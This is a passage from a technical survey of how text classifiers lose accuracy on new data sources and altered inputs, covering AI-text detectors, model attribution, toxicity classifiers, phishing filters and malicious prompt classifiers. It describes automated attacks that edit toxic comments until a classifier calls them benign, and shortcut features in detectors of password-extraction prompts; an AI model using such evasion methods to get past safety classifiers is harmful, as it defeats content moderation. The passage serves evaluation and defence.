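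Retraining Mistral 24B on the newer models' answers raised its accuracy on them from 65.4% to 69.7%. Singh and colleagues give this gain as 7.6 points in their text, which does not match the accuracies they list. On newer models' answers, a judge fine-tuned on older ones is a little less accurate than a retrained judge but far more accurate than an untuned one.

### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors lose much more accuracy. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked whether published specialised detectors outperform plain fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the training data of four benchmarks and compared it with the detector that each benchmark's creators had proposed or recommended.

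On the original data, RoBERTa did about as well or better. Its clearest win was on peer reviews of scientific papers. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of human reviews, RoBERTa caught all the reviews written by GPT-4o, while the specialised detector caught 63.5%. On the FAID benchmark, which has a third label for text that a person and a model wrote together, RoBERTa was slightly behind, with 93.7% against 95.6%.

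FAID also separates a change in the model that wrote the text from a change in the kind of text. Its training data is student theses and paper abstracts, and the new kind of text is English language exam essays.

| FAID test set | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | FAID's own detector |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same models | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| Same kinds of text, new models | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| New kind of text, same models | 72.7% | 62.8% |
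| New kind of text, new models | 67.7% | 66.6% |

RoBERTa lost 1 point on text from new models and 21 points on a new kind of text. The drop on new models may be small because those models (Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) write much like the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models in the training data.

Shen and colleagues next tested each fine-tuned RoBERTa on the other benchmarks. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in the test set. A detector that flagged texts at random would catch 1%.

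| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

MAGE is the broadest of the four benchmarks, covering ten kinds of text and 27 language models, but the detector trained on it didn't transfer best. The MIRAGE detector, trained on only 1,000 texts, did better on peer reviews. Combining benchmarks didn't solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, their best result on MAGE was an AUC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Their best on FAID was 0.83, below the 0.92 of the detector trained on MIRAGE alone.

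Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences between cells mean little, but the gap between 80% and 4% is far too large for variation between runs to explain.

In one exception to these drops, the MAGE detector caught 89.6% of the machine-written answers in HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions, a higher share than it caught on MAGE itself. Early ChatGPT answers are probably easy to recognise. A developer who tested only on HC3 would have concluded that the detector transfers without loss.

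### Which mistakes the detectors make

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the kind of text. They trained on nine of MAGE's ten kinds, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. The average AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 when the training data included all ten. The loss was larger at the threshold that flags 1% of human texts, where the share of machine-written texts caught fell from 80% to 59%. For news articles it was 27%.

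The result would be worse in practice, because that threshold was chosen using the test labels. Shen and colleagues also looked at the detectors' raw probabilities for 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine-written ones. The detectors gave a probability below 5% or above 95% in 99.4% of cases, and were right in only 69% of those. Almost all the mistakes were on human texts, 60.4% of which got at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.

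A university that used such a detector on a kind of writing missing from the training data would accuse most of its honest students. The AUC stays high because the machine-written texts tend to get even higher probabilities than the human ones. The same happened when the detector trained on all of MAGE was tested on four new datasets with text by GPT-4. AUC fell by about 0.01, but the average of the recalls on human and machine text fell from 89.2% to 76.0%.

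### A task that transfers: which model wrote this?

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify whether Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B or Mistral 7B wrote a given response. For each of four prompt sets, they gave all four models the same prompts, collected 10,000 training responses from each model, and fine-tuned LLM2vec, an embedding model built from an LLM, with a new output layer. They then tested every classifier on all four prompt sets. Random guessing would be 25% accurate.

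| Tested on responses to | Classifier trained on the same set | Best classifier trained on another set | Worst classifier trained on another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 96.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Cosmopedia | 99.8% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| LmsysChat | 91.8% | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| WildChat | 95.7% | 94.9% | 92.0% |

LmsysChat and WildChat contain real conversations with users, UltraChat is mostly synthetic dialogue, and Cosmopedia's prompts are for generating training text. Despite these differences, accuracy on a new set never fell below 88.3%. The Cosmopedia classifier scored this low on LmsysChat, a drop of 11.5 points, but 8 of those points reflect a harder test set, since even the classifier trained on LmsysChat scores only 91.8% there. Classifiers trained on another set were never more than 3.7 points less accurate than the one trained on the target set.

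Sun and colleagues altered the responses in several ways, retraining the classifier each time, to find which features of a text identify the model that wrote it. Accuracy was still 88.9% with punctuation removed and the words shuffled, but only 38.6% with the letters shuffled. Much of the evidence is therefore in a model's choice of words, including how often it writes "the" and "and". Word choice isn't the only evidence, because accuracy was still 92.2% after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased every response.

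The classifier does fail on text from a model it wasn't trained on. In a version of the experiment with chat services, Sun and colleagues left one model out of training and then tested the classifier on that model's responses. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. Grok wasn't among the labels, so every answer was wrong, and a user would have had no sign that the text came from an unfamiliar model.

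### Why some tasks transfer and others don't

Detecting AI text and identifying the model that wrote it both depend on the writing habits of language models, but on new kinds of text, detection accuracy drops sharply while identification accuracy hardly changes. The most likely reason is that "written by Gemma 2 9B" describes a single writer, whose habits carry over from recipes to history essays, whereas "written by a person" covers everybody, and a training set can include only a few kinds of human writing. When a detector trained on theses is tested on exam essays, the machine text looks much as it did in training, but the human text is largely new.

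The errors fit this explanation. On new kinds of text, Shen and colleagues' detectors mostly recognised the machine-written texts and misjudged the human ones. On FAID, text from a new model reduced accuracy only slightly. Phishing filters have a similar problem with legitimate mail, which ranges from contracts to chain letters. Bobe and colleagues found signs that their best filter treated a formal style as evidence that an email was legitimate.

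How much a judge still benefits from fine-tuning depends on whether the task stays the same. Singh and colleagues' judges always had to find the correct answer to a problem, and Mistral 24B kept about three quarters of its gain from fine-tuning when the problems were new. Prometheus had learned to give scores, which helped it little when it was prompted to make a comparison.

So before running any test, a developer can ask whether the evidence for each label would look the same in the new source. The answer is only a guide, because these studies differ in much more than their labels. Sun and colleagues used a larger model than RoBERTa, and all their texts are responses to prompts, which may make their four sources more alike than theses and exam essays. Fine-tuning one model on both tasks, with people and language models answering the same prompts, would give a fairer comparison.

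## Altered inputs: how to make them and what they do to accuracy

A tester who can't get labelled texts from a new source can alter the original test set instead. The class frequencies and the label scheme stay the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from the alteration, as long as the original labels are still correct. Deeper changes to the text are more likely to make those labels wrong.

### Typos, other words, paraphrase and style

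Here is an invented negative review with four alterations, from the shallowest to the deepest:

| Alteration | Text |
|---|---|
| None | This kettle is slow and the lid leaks. |
| Typos | This kettel is slwo and the lid laeks. |
| Word substitution | This kettle is sluggish and the lid drips. |
| Paraphrase | Water takes ages to boil, and some of it escapes from under the lid. |
| Change of style | sooo slow lol and the lid leaks everywhere #kettlefail |

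Typos almost never change the correct label, and a reader hardly notices them. But a language model may split "slwo" into tokens that have little to do with "slow", and it then has to infer the word from the rest of the sentence.

The risk of word substitution depends on where the new words come from. Song and colleagues used a tool in which BERT predicts a word that fits the surrounding text. It may change "This kettle is slow" to "This kettle is great", since both words fit, and the altered review would then praise the kettle but keep its negative label.

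Testers usually make paraphrases by translating a text into another language and back, or by prompting an LLM. A paraphrase changes the sentence structure as well as the words, and it can soften an insult or a complaint. A change of style also alters the tone, which is often part of the evidence for sentiment or toxicity but has little to do with the topic of a news story.

In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested how a change of style affects news topic classification. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the 7,600 test articles of AG News as social media posts. Accuracy fell from 94.43% to 88.57% for fine-tuned BERT and from 94.87% to 88.99% for fine-tuned T5-large, a drop of 5.9 points each. Class frequencies can't have contributed to the drop, because both versions of the test set have 1,900 texts per topic.

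Some of that drop may come from faulty rewriting. GPT-3.5 Turbo's first attempt was unusable in 512 cases, typically because the post was almost identical to the article or contained only emojis, and it had to try again. It also invented details, such as the hashtag #Olympics2021 in a story from a much older dataset. O'Brien and colleagues didn't check every post by hand.

Song and colleagues took their BERT classifier from this study and report the same 88.57% for it on tweets, so their "tweets" are almost certainly these rewritten articles, not posts that people wrote. If so, the drop of about 6 points on news topics for BERT and T5-large measures a change of style rather than source, which also helps explain why it is so much smaller than the drops on sentiment.

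### Added text and automated search

A tester can also add a distracting sentence, such as "The box arrived on a Tuesday," without changing the original words. This is fairly unlikely to change the correct label in toxicity classification, because an insult is still an insult whatever follows it. In sentiment analysis, a long neutral addition may lead some annotators to label a clear complaint as neutral.

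All these alterations can be made at random, or a program can search for one that changes the classifier's prediction by trying many edits and checking the prediction after each. Random typos show how often ordinary misspelling causes mistakes, whereas a search shows whether a harmful edit exists. The two error rates aren't comparable, and the error rate from a search also depends on how long the search runs and which classifier it runs against.

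A search is also more likely to make the labels wrong, because one way to change an accurate classifier's prediction is to change what the text means.

### Checking that the label still holds

*TaeBench* (2024) indicates how many automatic alterations fail a check. It covers more than 20 search methods that alter toxic comments until a classifier calls them benign. One method turned "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" into "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!", which the classifier correctly called benign.

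The methods produced 940,000 altered comments, of which 264,000 (28%) made it into the final dataset. To qualify, a comment had to mislead the classifier, be reasonably grammatical, look like something a person would write, and still be toxic. A comment could therefore be rejected for failing any one of these requirements. *TaeBench* describes a two-stage check in which models label the altered texts and people then verify the quality.

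Rewrites by a strong LLM need checking too. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the short statements in ToxiGen with two prompts. The first asked it to imitate comments from the training data and allowed it to change details. The second told it to keep the meaning and, for toxicity, not to soften or remove any insult. Song and colleagues then combined a classifier's predictions on the original and its rewrites. Fine-tuned T5-large scored 65.78% on the originals alone, 58.47% with rewrites from the first prompt added, and 67.58% with rewrites from the second added. The scores of BERT and Llama 2 changed in much the same way. Most of the loss under the first prompt probably came from rewrites that were no longer toxic, and a tester who used only that prompt would have blamed the classifiers.

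When people can't read every altered text, they can review a random sample. The reviewers should label the altered texts under the original rules, without seeing the old label or the classifier's prediction. They should also label some unaltered texts, because annotators disagree about those as well. Suppose they find that the correct label has changed for 12 of 200 altered texts, or 6%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 3.5% to 10.2%. Changed labels could then account for most of an 8-point fall in the classifier's accuracy.

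Reviewing only the altered texts on which the prediction changed takes less work, but it misses texts whose correct label changed while the classifier kept its old answer. These mistakes are counted as correct, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Altering the instruction

Some robustness studies add typos to the instruction that comes with each text, or paraphrase the instruction. The correct labels still apply because the text to be classified hasn't changed.

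However, this result concerns changes to the instruction rather than to the texts being classified. The developer writes the instruction once and can keep it fixed, whereas users write new texts every day. A badly chosen instruction can also lower accuracy on every text. A classifier with an added output layer may not have an instruction.

### AdvCivil and its class frequencies

Some of the largest accuracy drops reported for fine-tuned classifiers come from AdvCivil, a set of about 820 altered comments. Yuan and colleagues made it from Civil Comments with an automated attack that adds typos and distracting sentences. Three annotators then removed comments whose label no longer held or that no longer made sense. The altered comments remain very similar to the originals, with a SimCSE score of 95.17 out of 100.

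Fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 97.71% on Civil Comments and 27.67% on AdvCivil, a drop of 70 points. BERT dropped by 58 points and T5-large by 44. But some prompted models scored higher on AdvCivil than on Civil Comments. T0-3B, a T5-based model trained to follow instructions, rose from 10.60% to 80.92%.

The label counts that O'Brien and colleagues give for the two datasets explain this. Only 7,777 of the 97,320 test texts in Civil Comments are toxic, or 8%. In AdvCivil, 672 of 824 are toxic, or 82%. The first two rows of this table show what a classifier would score if it always gave the same answer:

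| Classifier | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 92.0% | 18.4% |
| Always "toxic" | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 88.46% | 30.46% |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.57% | 46.97% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 97.71% | 27.67% |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 86.32% | 60.75% |
| T5-3B, untuned | 21.03% | 75.94% |
| T0-3B, prompted | 10.60% | 80.92% |
| Llama 7B, prompted with examples | 89.70% | 20.17% |
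| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 76.10% | 80.57% |

T0-3B must have called nearly everything toxic, and the prompted Llama 7B nearly everything benign, so their scores on AdvCivil are almost useless for measuring the effect of typos or distracting sentences. The same problem affects the comparison between fine-tuned and untuned T5-3B. The untuned model scored 15 points higher on AdvCivil only because it called most comments toxic, and it got 79% of Civil Comments wrong.

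Class frequencies can account for at most 21 points of Llama 2's 70-point drop on AdvCivil. Llama 2 made about 2,230 mistakes on Civil Comments, which contains 7,777 toxic comments. Even if every mistake was a missed toxic comment, it caught at least 71% of the toxic ones. A classifier that caught 71% of toxic comments and labeled every benign comment correctly would score 77% on AdvCivil, 21 points below Llama 2's score on Civil Comments.

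Llama 2's recall on toxic comments was at least 35 points lower in AdvCivil than in Civil Comments, and class frequencies have no effect on this difference. It got 228 of the 824 AdvCivil comments right, so it caught at most 34% of the toxic ones, compared with at least 71% in Civil Comments. Song and colleagues give a slightly higher AdvCivil score of 29.73% in another table, which would raise the 34% to 36%.

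The same calculation doesn't show whether the alterations lowered the accuracy of BERT and T5-large, because both models made more mistakes on Civil Comments than there are toxic comments in it. If BERT classified only 16% of toxic comments and 95% of benign ones correctly, it would score about 88% on Civil Comments and 30% on AdvCivil even if the alterations had no effect on it. Recalls of 36% on toxic comments and 95% on benign ones would likewise account for T5-large's scores on both datasets.

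Recalls this low are unlikely, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the version of each classifier with the best average F1 over the two classes. A BERT that missed 84% of toxic comments would probably not have been the one they chose. They also had a 7-billion-parameter LLM paraphrase the test texts. Combining BERT's predictions on each original and four paraphrases of it raised accuracy on AdvCivil from about 30% to 63%. With the paraphrases, BERT must have caught at least 54% of the toxic comments, compared with at most 37% without them.

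BERT's accuracy also rose by 2 points on Civil Comments, where 92% of texts are benign, so the paraphrases didn't simply make it call more comments toxic. Paraphrasing most likely removed many of the typos and distracting sentences that had misled BERT. Much of BERT's drop is therefore probably real, but we can't know its exact size without the recall for each class.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than any of the fine-tuned models on AdvCivil, and it didn't do so by simply labelling everything toxic. Its scores in the table are roughly what it would get if it correctly classified about 82% of toxic and 76% of benign comments in both datasets, so the alterations may have had little effect on it. But the attack searches for edits that mislead a particular model, presumably not GPT-3.5 Turbo, so AdvCivil may be an easier test for it.

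### Substituted words and paraphrases

Two studies also tested simpler alterations. O'Brien and colleagues altered Amazon reviews, the kind of text the classifiers were trained on, and Song and colleagues altered sentences from SST-5. Both inserted or replaced words with a probability of 30% per word, up to ten words per text, and translated texts into German and back. Both wanted to know whether combining predictions on several versions of a text improves accuracy, so the accuracies they report are for combined predictions on the original text and four altered copies.

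| Test set | Classifier | Original alone | Words inserted | Words replaced | Translated and back | Paraphrased by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | BERT, fine-tuned | 90.38% | 90.48% | 89.96% | 89.05% | 90.54% |
| Amazon | T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.12% | 88.40% | 85.78% | 87.22% | 89.90% |
| Amazon | Falcon 7B, prompted | 90.49% | 89.41% | 86.58% | 87.14% | 90.35% |
| SST-5 | BERT, fine-tuned | 68.47% | 68.47% | 64.93% | 66.60% | 71.7% |
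| SST-5 | T5-large, fine-tuned | 76.12% | 74.35% | 70.34% | 69.12% | 76.4% |
| SST-5 | Llama 2, fine-tuned | 74.16% | 66.98% | 57.93% | 65.58% | – |

Replacing words lowered accuracy the most in four of the six rows. On SST-5, Llama 2 lost 16 points, T5-large lost 6 and BERT lost 4. Paraphrasing by an LLM changes more of the wording, but it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points and raised BERT's accuracy on SST-5 by 3 points.

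A likely reason for this difference is that some alterations changed the correct label. A sentence in SST has about 19 words on average, so the tool replaces five or six of them, and it doesn't need to preserve their meaning. An LLM asked to paraphrase a sentence usually preserves its meaning. Amazon reviews average 55 words, so the limit of ten replacements leaves most of the text unchanged. Neither study checked how many labels had changed, so Llama 2's 16-point loss could include many predictions that were counted as errors but were right for the altered sentence.

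Combining predictions also makes it harder to tell how the alterations themselves affect accuracy. Llama 2's accuracy on the restyled news articles rose from about 87% to more than 90% with each of the three cruder alterations, but random extra words are unlikely to make a news story clearer. Voting may instead have overruled outputs that named none of the four topics. To measure robustness, a tester should score each altered copy separately.

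### Do larger models cope better?

Measurements don't consistently show that larger models lose less accuracy on misspelled text, although there are reasons to expect it. Larger models usually train on more text, including forum posts full of misspellings, and they may be better at working out a damaged word from its context.

In Yuan and colleagues' results, the larger model did better on AdvCivil but worse on Civil Comments. Fine-tuned T5-3B scored 60.75% on AdvCivil and 86.32% on Civil Comments. The smaller T5 scored 57.47% and 87.15% in one table, and 50.67% and 88.63% in another. The larger T5 may just have been slightly more likely to label comments toxic, which would raise its score on AdvCivil, where most comments are toxic, and lower it on Civil Comments, where most are benign.

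Song and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Llama 2, the largest of their three models, lost the most accuracy on AdvCivil and on SST-5 with replaced words. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and pretraining. Song and colleagues also used BERT to choose the replacement words, which may have made them easier for BERT to handle. And they could average BERT's probabilities, whereas T5's and Llama 2's predictions could only be combined by voting. When Agrawal and colleagues altered instructions, Llama 3 8B likewise lost more accuracy than the much smaller Flan-T5 Large.

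The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a design and were trained on the same data in the same order. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between size and how much altered copies changed accuracy. When the copies had words replaced, accuracy on SST-5 changed by +0.2, −2.2 and +0.4 points respectively. These models appear to have been prompted without fine-tuning, and they were poor classifiers to begin with. They scored about 25% on the four news topics, no better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

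None of these tests isolates the effect of typos. AdvCivil mixes them with distracting sentences, and the others change whole words. A better experiment would be to fine-tune several sizes of one model on the same data and add typos to the test inputs at a few fixed rates, such as one word in 20 and one in 5. Recall for each class would show whether the larger versions classify misspelled text more accurately.

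### Do altered texts predict results on new sources?

Accuracy on altered inputs may not predict accuracy on new data, because an altered review has the same topic and annotators as the original. A classifier could label reviews correctly despite every typo and still fail on tweets whose annotators used a different boundary between neutral and positive. Testers may therefore still need to collect and label new data.

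For example, replacing words in Amazon reviews lowered BERT's score by 0.4 points, and no other alteration of those reviews lowered it by more than 1.3. But BERT scored 48 points lower on DynaSent than on Amazon. T5-large was more sensitive to every alteration of the Amazon reviews, yet it beat BERT on all three other sentiment datasets. A tester who used the altered reviews to choose between them would have picked BERT, the worse classifier for new sources.

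Yuan and colleagues found an apparent conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Among the many toxicity classifiers they trained, those that scored higher on Civil Comments tended to score higher on ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, but lower on AdvCivil. They suggest that classifiers raise their score on Civil Comments partly by relying on shortcuts, which the alterations in AdvCivil remove.

Class frequencies are a simpler explanation. A classifier that starts answering "benign" more often will usually become more accurate on Civil Comments, where 92% of texts are benign, and less accurate on AdvCivil, where 18% are. It may well become more accurate on ToxiGen and Implicit Hate too, since 58% and 62% of their texts are benign. Shortcuts could still contribute, but plots of overall accuracy can't separate the two explanations.

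The same doubt applies to FreeLB, a training method that makes small changes to the word vectors during fine-tuning. It raised the smaller T5's score on AdvCivil by 6 points and lowered it by 1 to 2 points on ToxiGen and Implicit Hate. This could mean resistance to alterations doesn't carry over to new sources. But accuracy on Civil Comments also fell by 1.5 points, as it would if FreeLB had mainly made the classifier more likely to call a comment toxic.

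## Causes in the data: differing labels and shortcuts

The right response to a drop in accuracy depends on its cause. If the annotators of the new dataset followed different rules, extra training on the old labels won't help. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, it may improve with more varied training data.

The tester can check for two causes using the predictions alone, by recomputing both accuracies at the same class frequencies and by counting unreadable outputs. If a drop remains, the labels are the best thing to check next. Relabelling a few hundred texts needs no training runs, and a tester who misses a difference in labelling could end up looking for a shortcut that doesn't exist.

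### The same label with different meanings

In the sentiment data of Yuan and colleagues, an Amazon review is labelled neutral if its writer gave three stars, while a SemEval tweet is labelled neutral if annotators judged it neither positive nor negative. Three-star reviews often mix praise and complaint, as in the invented example "Great sound, but the strap broke in a week". A tweet such as "The concert starts at eight" contains no opinion. A classifier trained on the reviews may therefore have learned that "neutral" means mixed, and its training data will have contained few texts that only state a fact.

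Definitions of toxicity differ even more. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English hate speech datasets covering 61 tasks, and note that very few computer science papers state which definition they follow. They define hate speech as abusive language that targets specific groups, and toxic speech as vulgar or profane language, which needn't be hateful. Under these definitions, "This bloody printer is broken again" might be toxic but isn't hateful. A politely worded insult to a nationality is hateful but not toxic, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted every hateful tweet in Implicit Hate as toxic, however polite.

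The label "hate speech" can mean different things in different datasets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, describes a comparison that found large differences between the "hate speech" in two well-known collections of tweets. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) cites a large experiment in which inconsistent definitions hampered transfer between datasets. Annotators may also depart from their dataset's definition, so *DefVerify* (2024) proposes a way to check whether a trained model's behaviour matches that definition.

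Texts that appear in more than one dataset let us compare the datasets' labels directly. Edman and colleagues reduced the labels of such texts to two classes and found 75 texts whose labels still conflicted. That is only 0.01% of their collection, but they don't say how many texts the datasets shared, so we can't tell how often the labels of shared texts conflicted.

### Relabelling a sample

When the datasets share no texts, the tester can have people label some of the new texts under the training data's rules. Suppose a sentiment classifier trained on reviews scores 92% on held-out reviews and 70% on 1,000 tweets, which means 300 apparent errors. The tester randomly draws 100 of these errors and 100 of the 700 correct predictions, shuffles them together, and hides both the dataset's label and the classifier's prediction. Annotators then label all 200 tweets. Here are some invented results:

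| Annotators' label under the training rules | 100 apparent errors | 100 correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the classifier's prediction | 45 | 94 |
| Matches only the dataset's label | 40 | – |
| Matches neither | 15 | 6 |

When the sample is scaled up to all 1,000 tweets, an estimated 135 of the 300 apparent errors were right under the training rules, and 42 of the 700 apparently correct predictions were wrong. Accuracy under those rules is therefore (135 + 658)/1,000 = 79.3%, with a 95% interval from about 75% to 84%. The drop shrinks from 22 points to 12.7, and the other 9.3 points come from the labels. A tester who relabelled only the errors would have calculated an accuracy of 83.5% and attributed too much of the drop to the labels.

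The changed labels also show the kind of disagreement. If most of the 45 tweets moved between neutral and positive, that boundary probably differs between the two datasets. If the changes are scattered across all three labels, careless labelling is more likely.

It's a good idea to have the annotators also label about 100 held-out reviews. Star ratings come from the reviewer, who knows things the text leaves out, so the annotators won't reproduce all of them. If they match the original label on only 85 of the 100 reviews, some of the changes among the tweets probably have nothing to do with differences between the datasets.

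Label differences aren't the main cause of the lost accuracy if the annotators agree with the dataset on nearly all the apparent errors. If they had agreed with the classifier on 5 errors instead of 45, accuracy under the training rules would have been 67.3%, slightly below the measured 70%. We have no such count for the drops of 40 points or more on SemEval, so we don't know how much of them is due to disagreement over labels.

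An easier check is to give an untuned model the new dataset's annotation rules in its prompt and see whether its accuracy rises. In a related analysis, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) assigns a main cause to each of 34 test sets on which a model called Jev, used without fine-tuning, didn't match the method from the original paper. These causes include unstated annotation conventions, very large or opaque sets of labels, and probabilities too coarse for the original method.

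The category "unstated conventions" applied if Jev's accuracy recovered once its questions stated the convention, which is good evidence for that cause. It also applied if the meaning of the labels depended on the dataset's guidelines, or if Jev systematically confused labels that only a convention separates. These last two criteria require judgement and aren't easy to apply consistently. An LLM drafted the causes, and the author who checked them changed 7 of the 34.

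*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) attributes the low benchmark scores of prompted models mostly to such conventions rather than to missing knowledge. A fine-tuned classifier may have more trouble with a new convention than a prompted model does, because it has already learned the one in its training data.

### When annotators disagree with each other

Relabelling works less well when annotators can't agree. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects agreement figures from earlier studies, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was 0.5 for comments on Wikipedia talk pages and 0.25 for tweets rated on a four-point toxicity scale. Among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech, it was 0.38, so a clear definition doesn't remove the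 problem.

Labels also depend on who the annotators are. In one of these studies, African American and LGBTQ annotators rated Civil Comments as more toxic than a control group did. A new group of annotators can therefore follow the written rules of the training data and still assign different labels.

For this reason, at least two people should label each text independently. If they agree on 80% of the texts, a classifier that agrees with each of them on 78% has little room to improve. The tester can also recompute the drop in accuracy using only the texts on which the annotators agree, although these texts are probably easier than the rest.

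### Label noise in the phishing study

Some labels are simply mistakes. If a share e of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's own, a classifier with true accuracy a will appear to score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a classifier's true accuracy is 95% and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 86%. A carelessly labeled new dataset can therefore produce a 9-point drop even if the classifier does as well on it as on the original data.

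Bobe and colleagues looked for mislabelled emails in their collections. Reading the predictions by hand, they found some clear cases, including an email labelled legitimate that began "Dear Sir. First, I must solicit your confidence in this transaction". Their best Gemma filter flagged emails when its prediction differed from the label and its confidence was above 91%. Nearly all of the flagged emails come from two of the three collections.

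| Collection | Emails checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 3,002 | 19 (0.6%) |
| Newer phishing collection | 18,634 | 4,038 (21.7%) |
| Enron | 33,107 | 5,777 (17.4%) |

Bobe and colleagues say that noise in SpamAssassin makes their filters look worse than they are, but Gemma flagged almost nothing in that collection.

The paper describes the flagged emails as potential mislabels and recommends checking them by hand, with good reason. It reports that of the 9,834 flagged emails, over 9,800 were labelled legitimate in the datasets but classified as spam by Gemma. About half of the Enron emails are labelled legitimate, so Gemma must have confidently classified roughly a third of those as spam. It seems more likely that many of these flags are false alarms than that a third of Enron's legitimate mail is really spam. If so, the true noise rate is well below 17%.

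A tester could also settle this by having people relabel 200 flagged and 200 unflagged emails in the same blind way. If the annotators confirmed most of the old labels on the flagged emails, label noise couldn't explain much of the filter's apparent error rate. Gemma can't check the labels itself, because every confident mistake it makes looks like a mistake in the dataset.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

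Once the tester has accounted for differing labels, the remaining errors are real mistakes, and the classifier may have made them by relying on a shortcut.

The classic example comes from natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence entails another. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first often entails the second. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer on Monday" entails "The doctor visited the lawyer". A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. But this rule gives the wrong answer for "The lawyer visited the doctor", which the first sentence doesn't entail even though it contains all the same words.

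A small calculation shows why training favours the rule. Suppose 1,000 training pairs have full word overlap, and 900 of them are entailed. Let w be the weight that the model gives to overlap, and p the probability of entailment that it assigns to these pairs. For the usual training loss, the average slope with respect to w over these pairs is

p − 0.9

Training moves w in the direction opposite to the slope. At the start p is about 0.5, so the slope is −0.4, and training increases w until p reaches 0.9. This lowers the average loss on these pairs from 0.69 to 0.33 without the model learning anything about word order.

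To reduce the loss further, the model must distinguish the 100 exceptions from the other 900. In a training set the size of MNLI (about 393,000 pairs), those exceptions would be one pair in 4,000, so learning word order would barely reduce the total loss. The problem wouldn't show up in the held-out score either.

Several rules may also fit the training data, and chance then helps decide which one a classifier learns. This probably explains why McCoy and colleagues' BERT classifiers, which differed only in their random seeds, varied so much on pairs like the doctor and lawyer example.

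That result is from 2019, and current models may well handle word order better. But shortcuts work because of patterns in the training data, so a better model can still learn them.

If a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, its predictions should change when the tester alters only that feature without changing the correct label. If they don't change, or if they change equally often in both directions, the shortcut is probably not the cause of the accuracy loss.

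### Features that depend on one dataset

The word overlap test works only for a shortcut that someone has already thought of. Fomin tried to find unknown shortcuts in the malicious prompt classifiers whose AUC was much lower on left-out datasets (LODO) than in cross-validation.

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that turns a language model's activations into a list of features. The one for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero per token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single recognisable idea, such as toxic roleplay. The classifier, a logistic regression, gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ, which is positive if the feature counts as evidence of an attack.

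Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, retrained the classifier, and compared the coefficients. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be the coefficient of feature j when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention score is

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

For example, suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 with all the data, and 1.9, 2.1 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15, which shows that most of its weight depended on the third dataset. A score near 1 means no single dataset matters much, and a negative score means leaving one out reversed what the feature counted as evidence for.

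Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 28% were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active about as often in malicious prompts as in benign ones. The other six were active clearly more often in malicious prompts, so they would have looked trustworthy in a simple comparison of the two classes. One of these six kept only 3% of its coefficient when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

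A feature can have a low score and still be a valid sign of an attack. Mosscap, the dataset of attempts to extract a password, accounts for six of the shortcut features. Almost no other dataset contains attacks of this kind, so a feature that detects requests for a password would lose most of its coefficient without Mosscap, even though such requests are attacks. Reading the texts in which a feature is most active can show whether it reflects the attack itself or something incidental, such as formatting.

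### Naming the source dataset

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% of the time using the model's original activations from the last layer. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

Developers can run this check on their own data before training anything else. If a classifier can't tell the sources apart, shortcuts based on the source are unlikely. High accuracy at telling them apart shows only that such shortcuts are available, because the activations contain much information that the malicious prompt classifier may never use.

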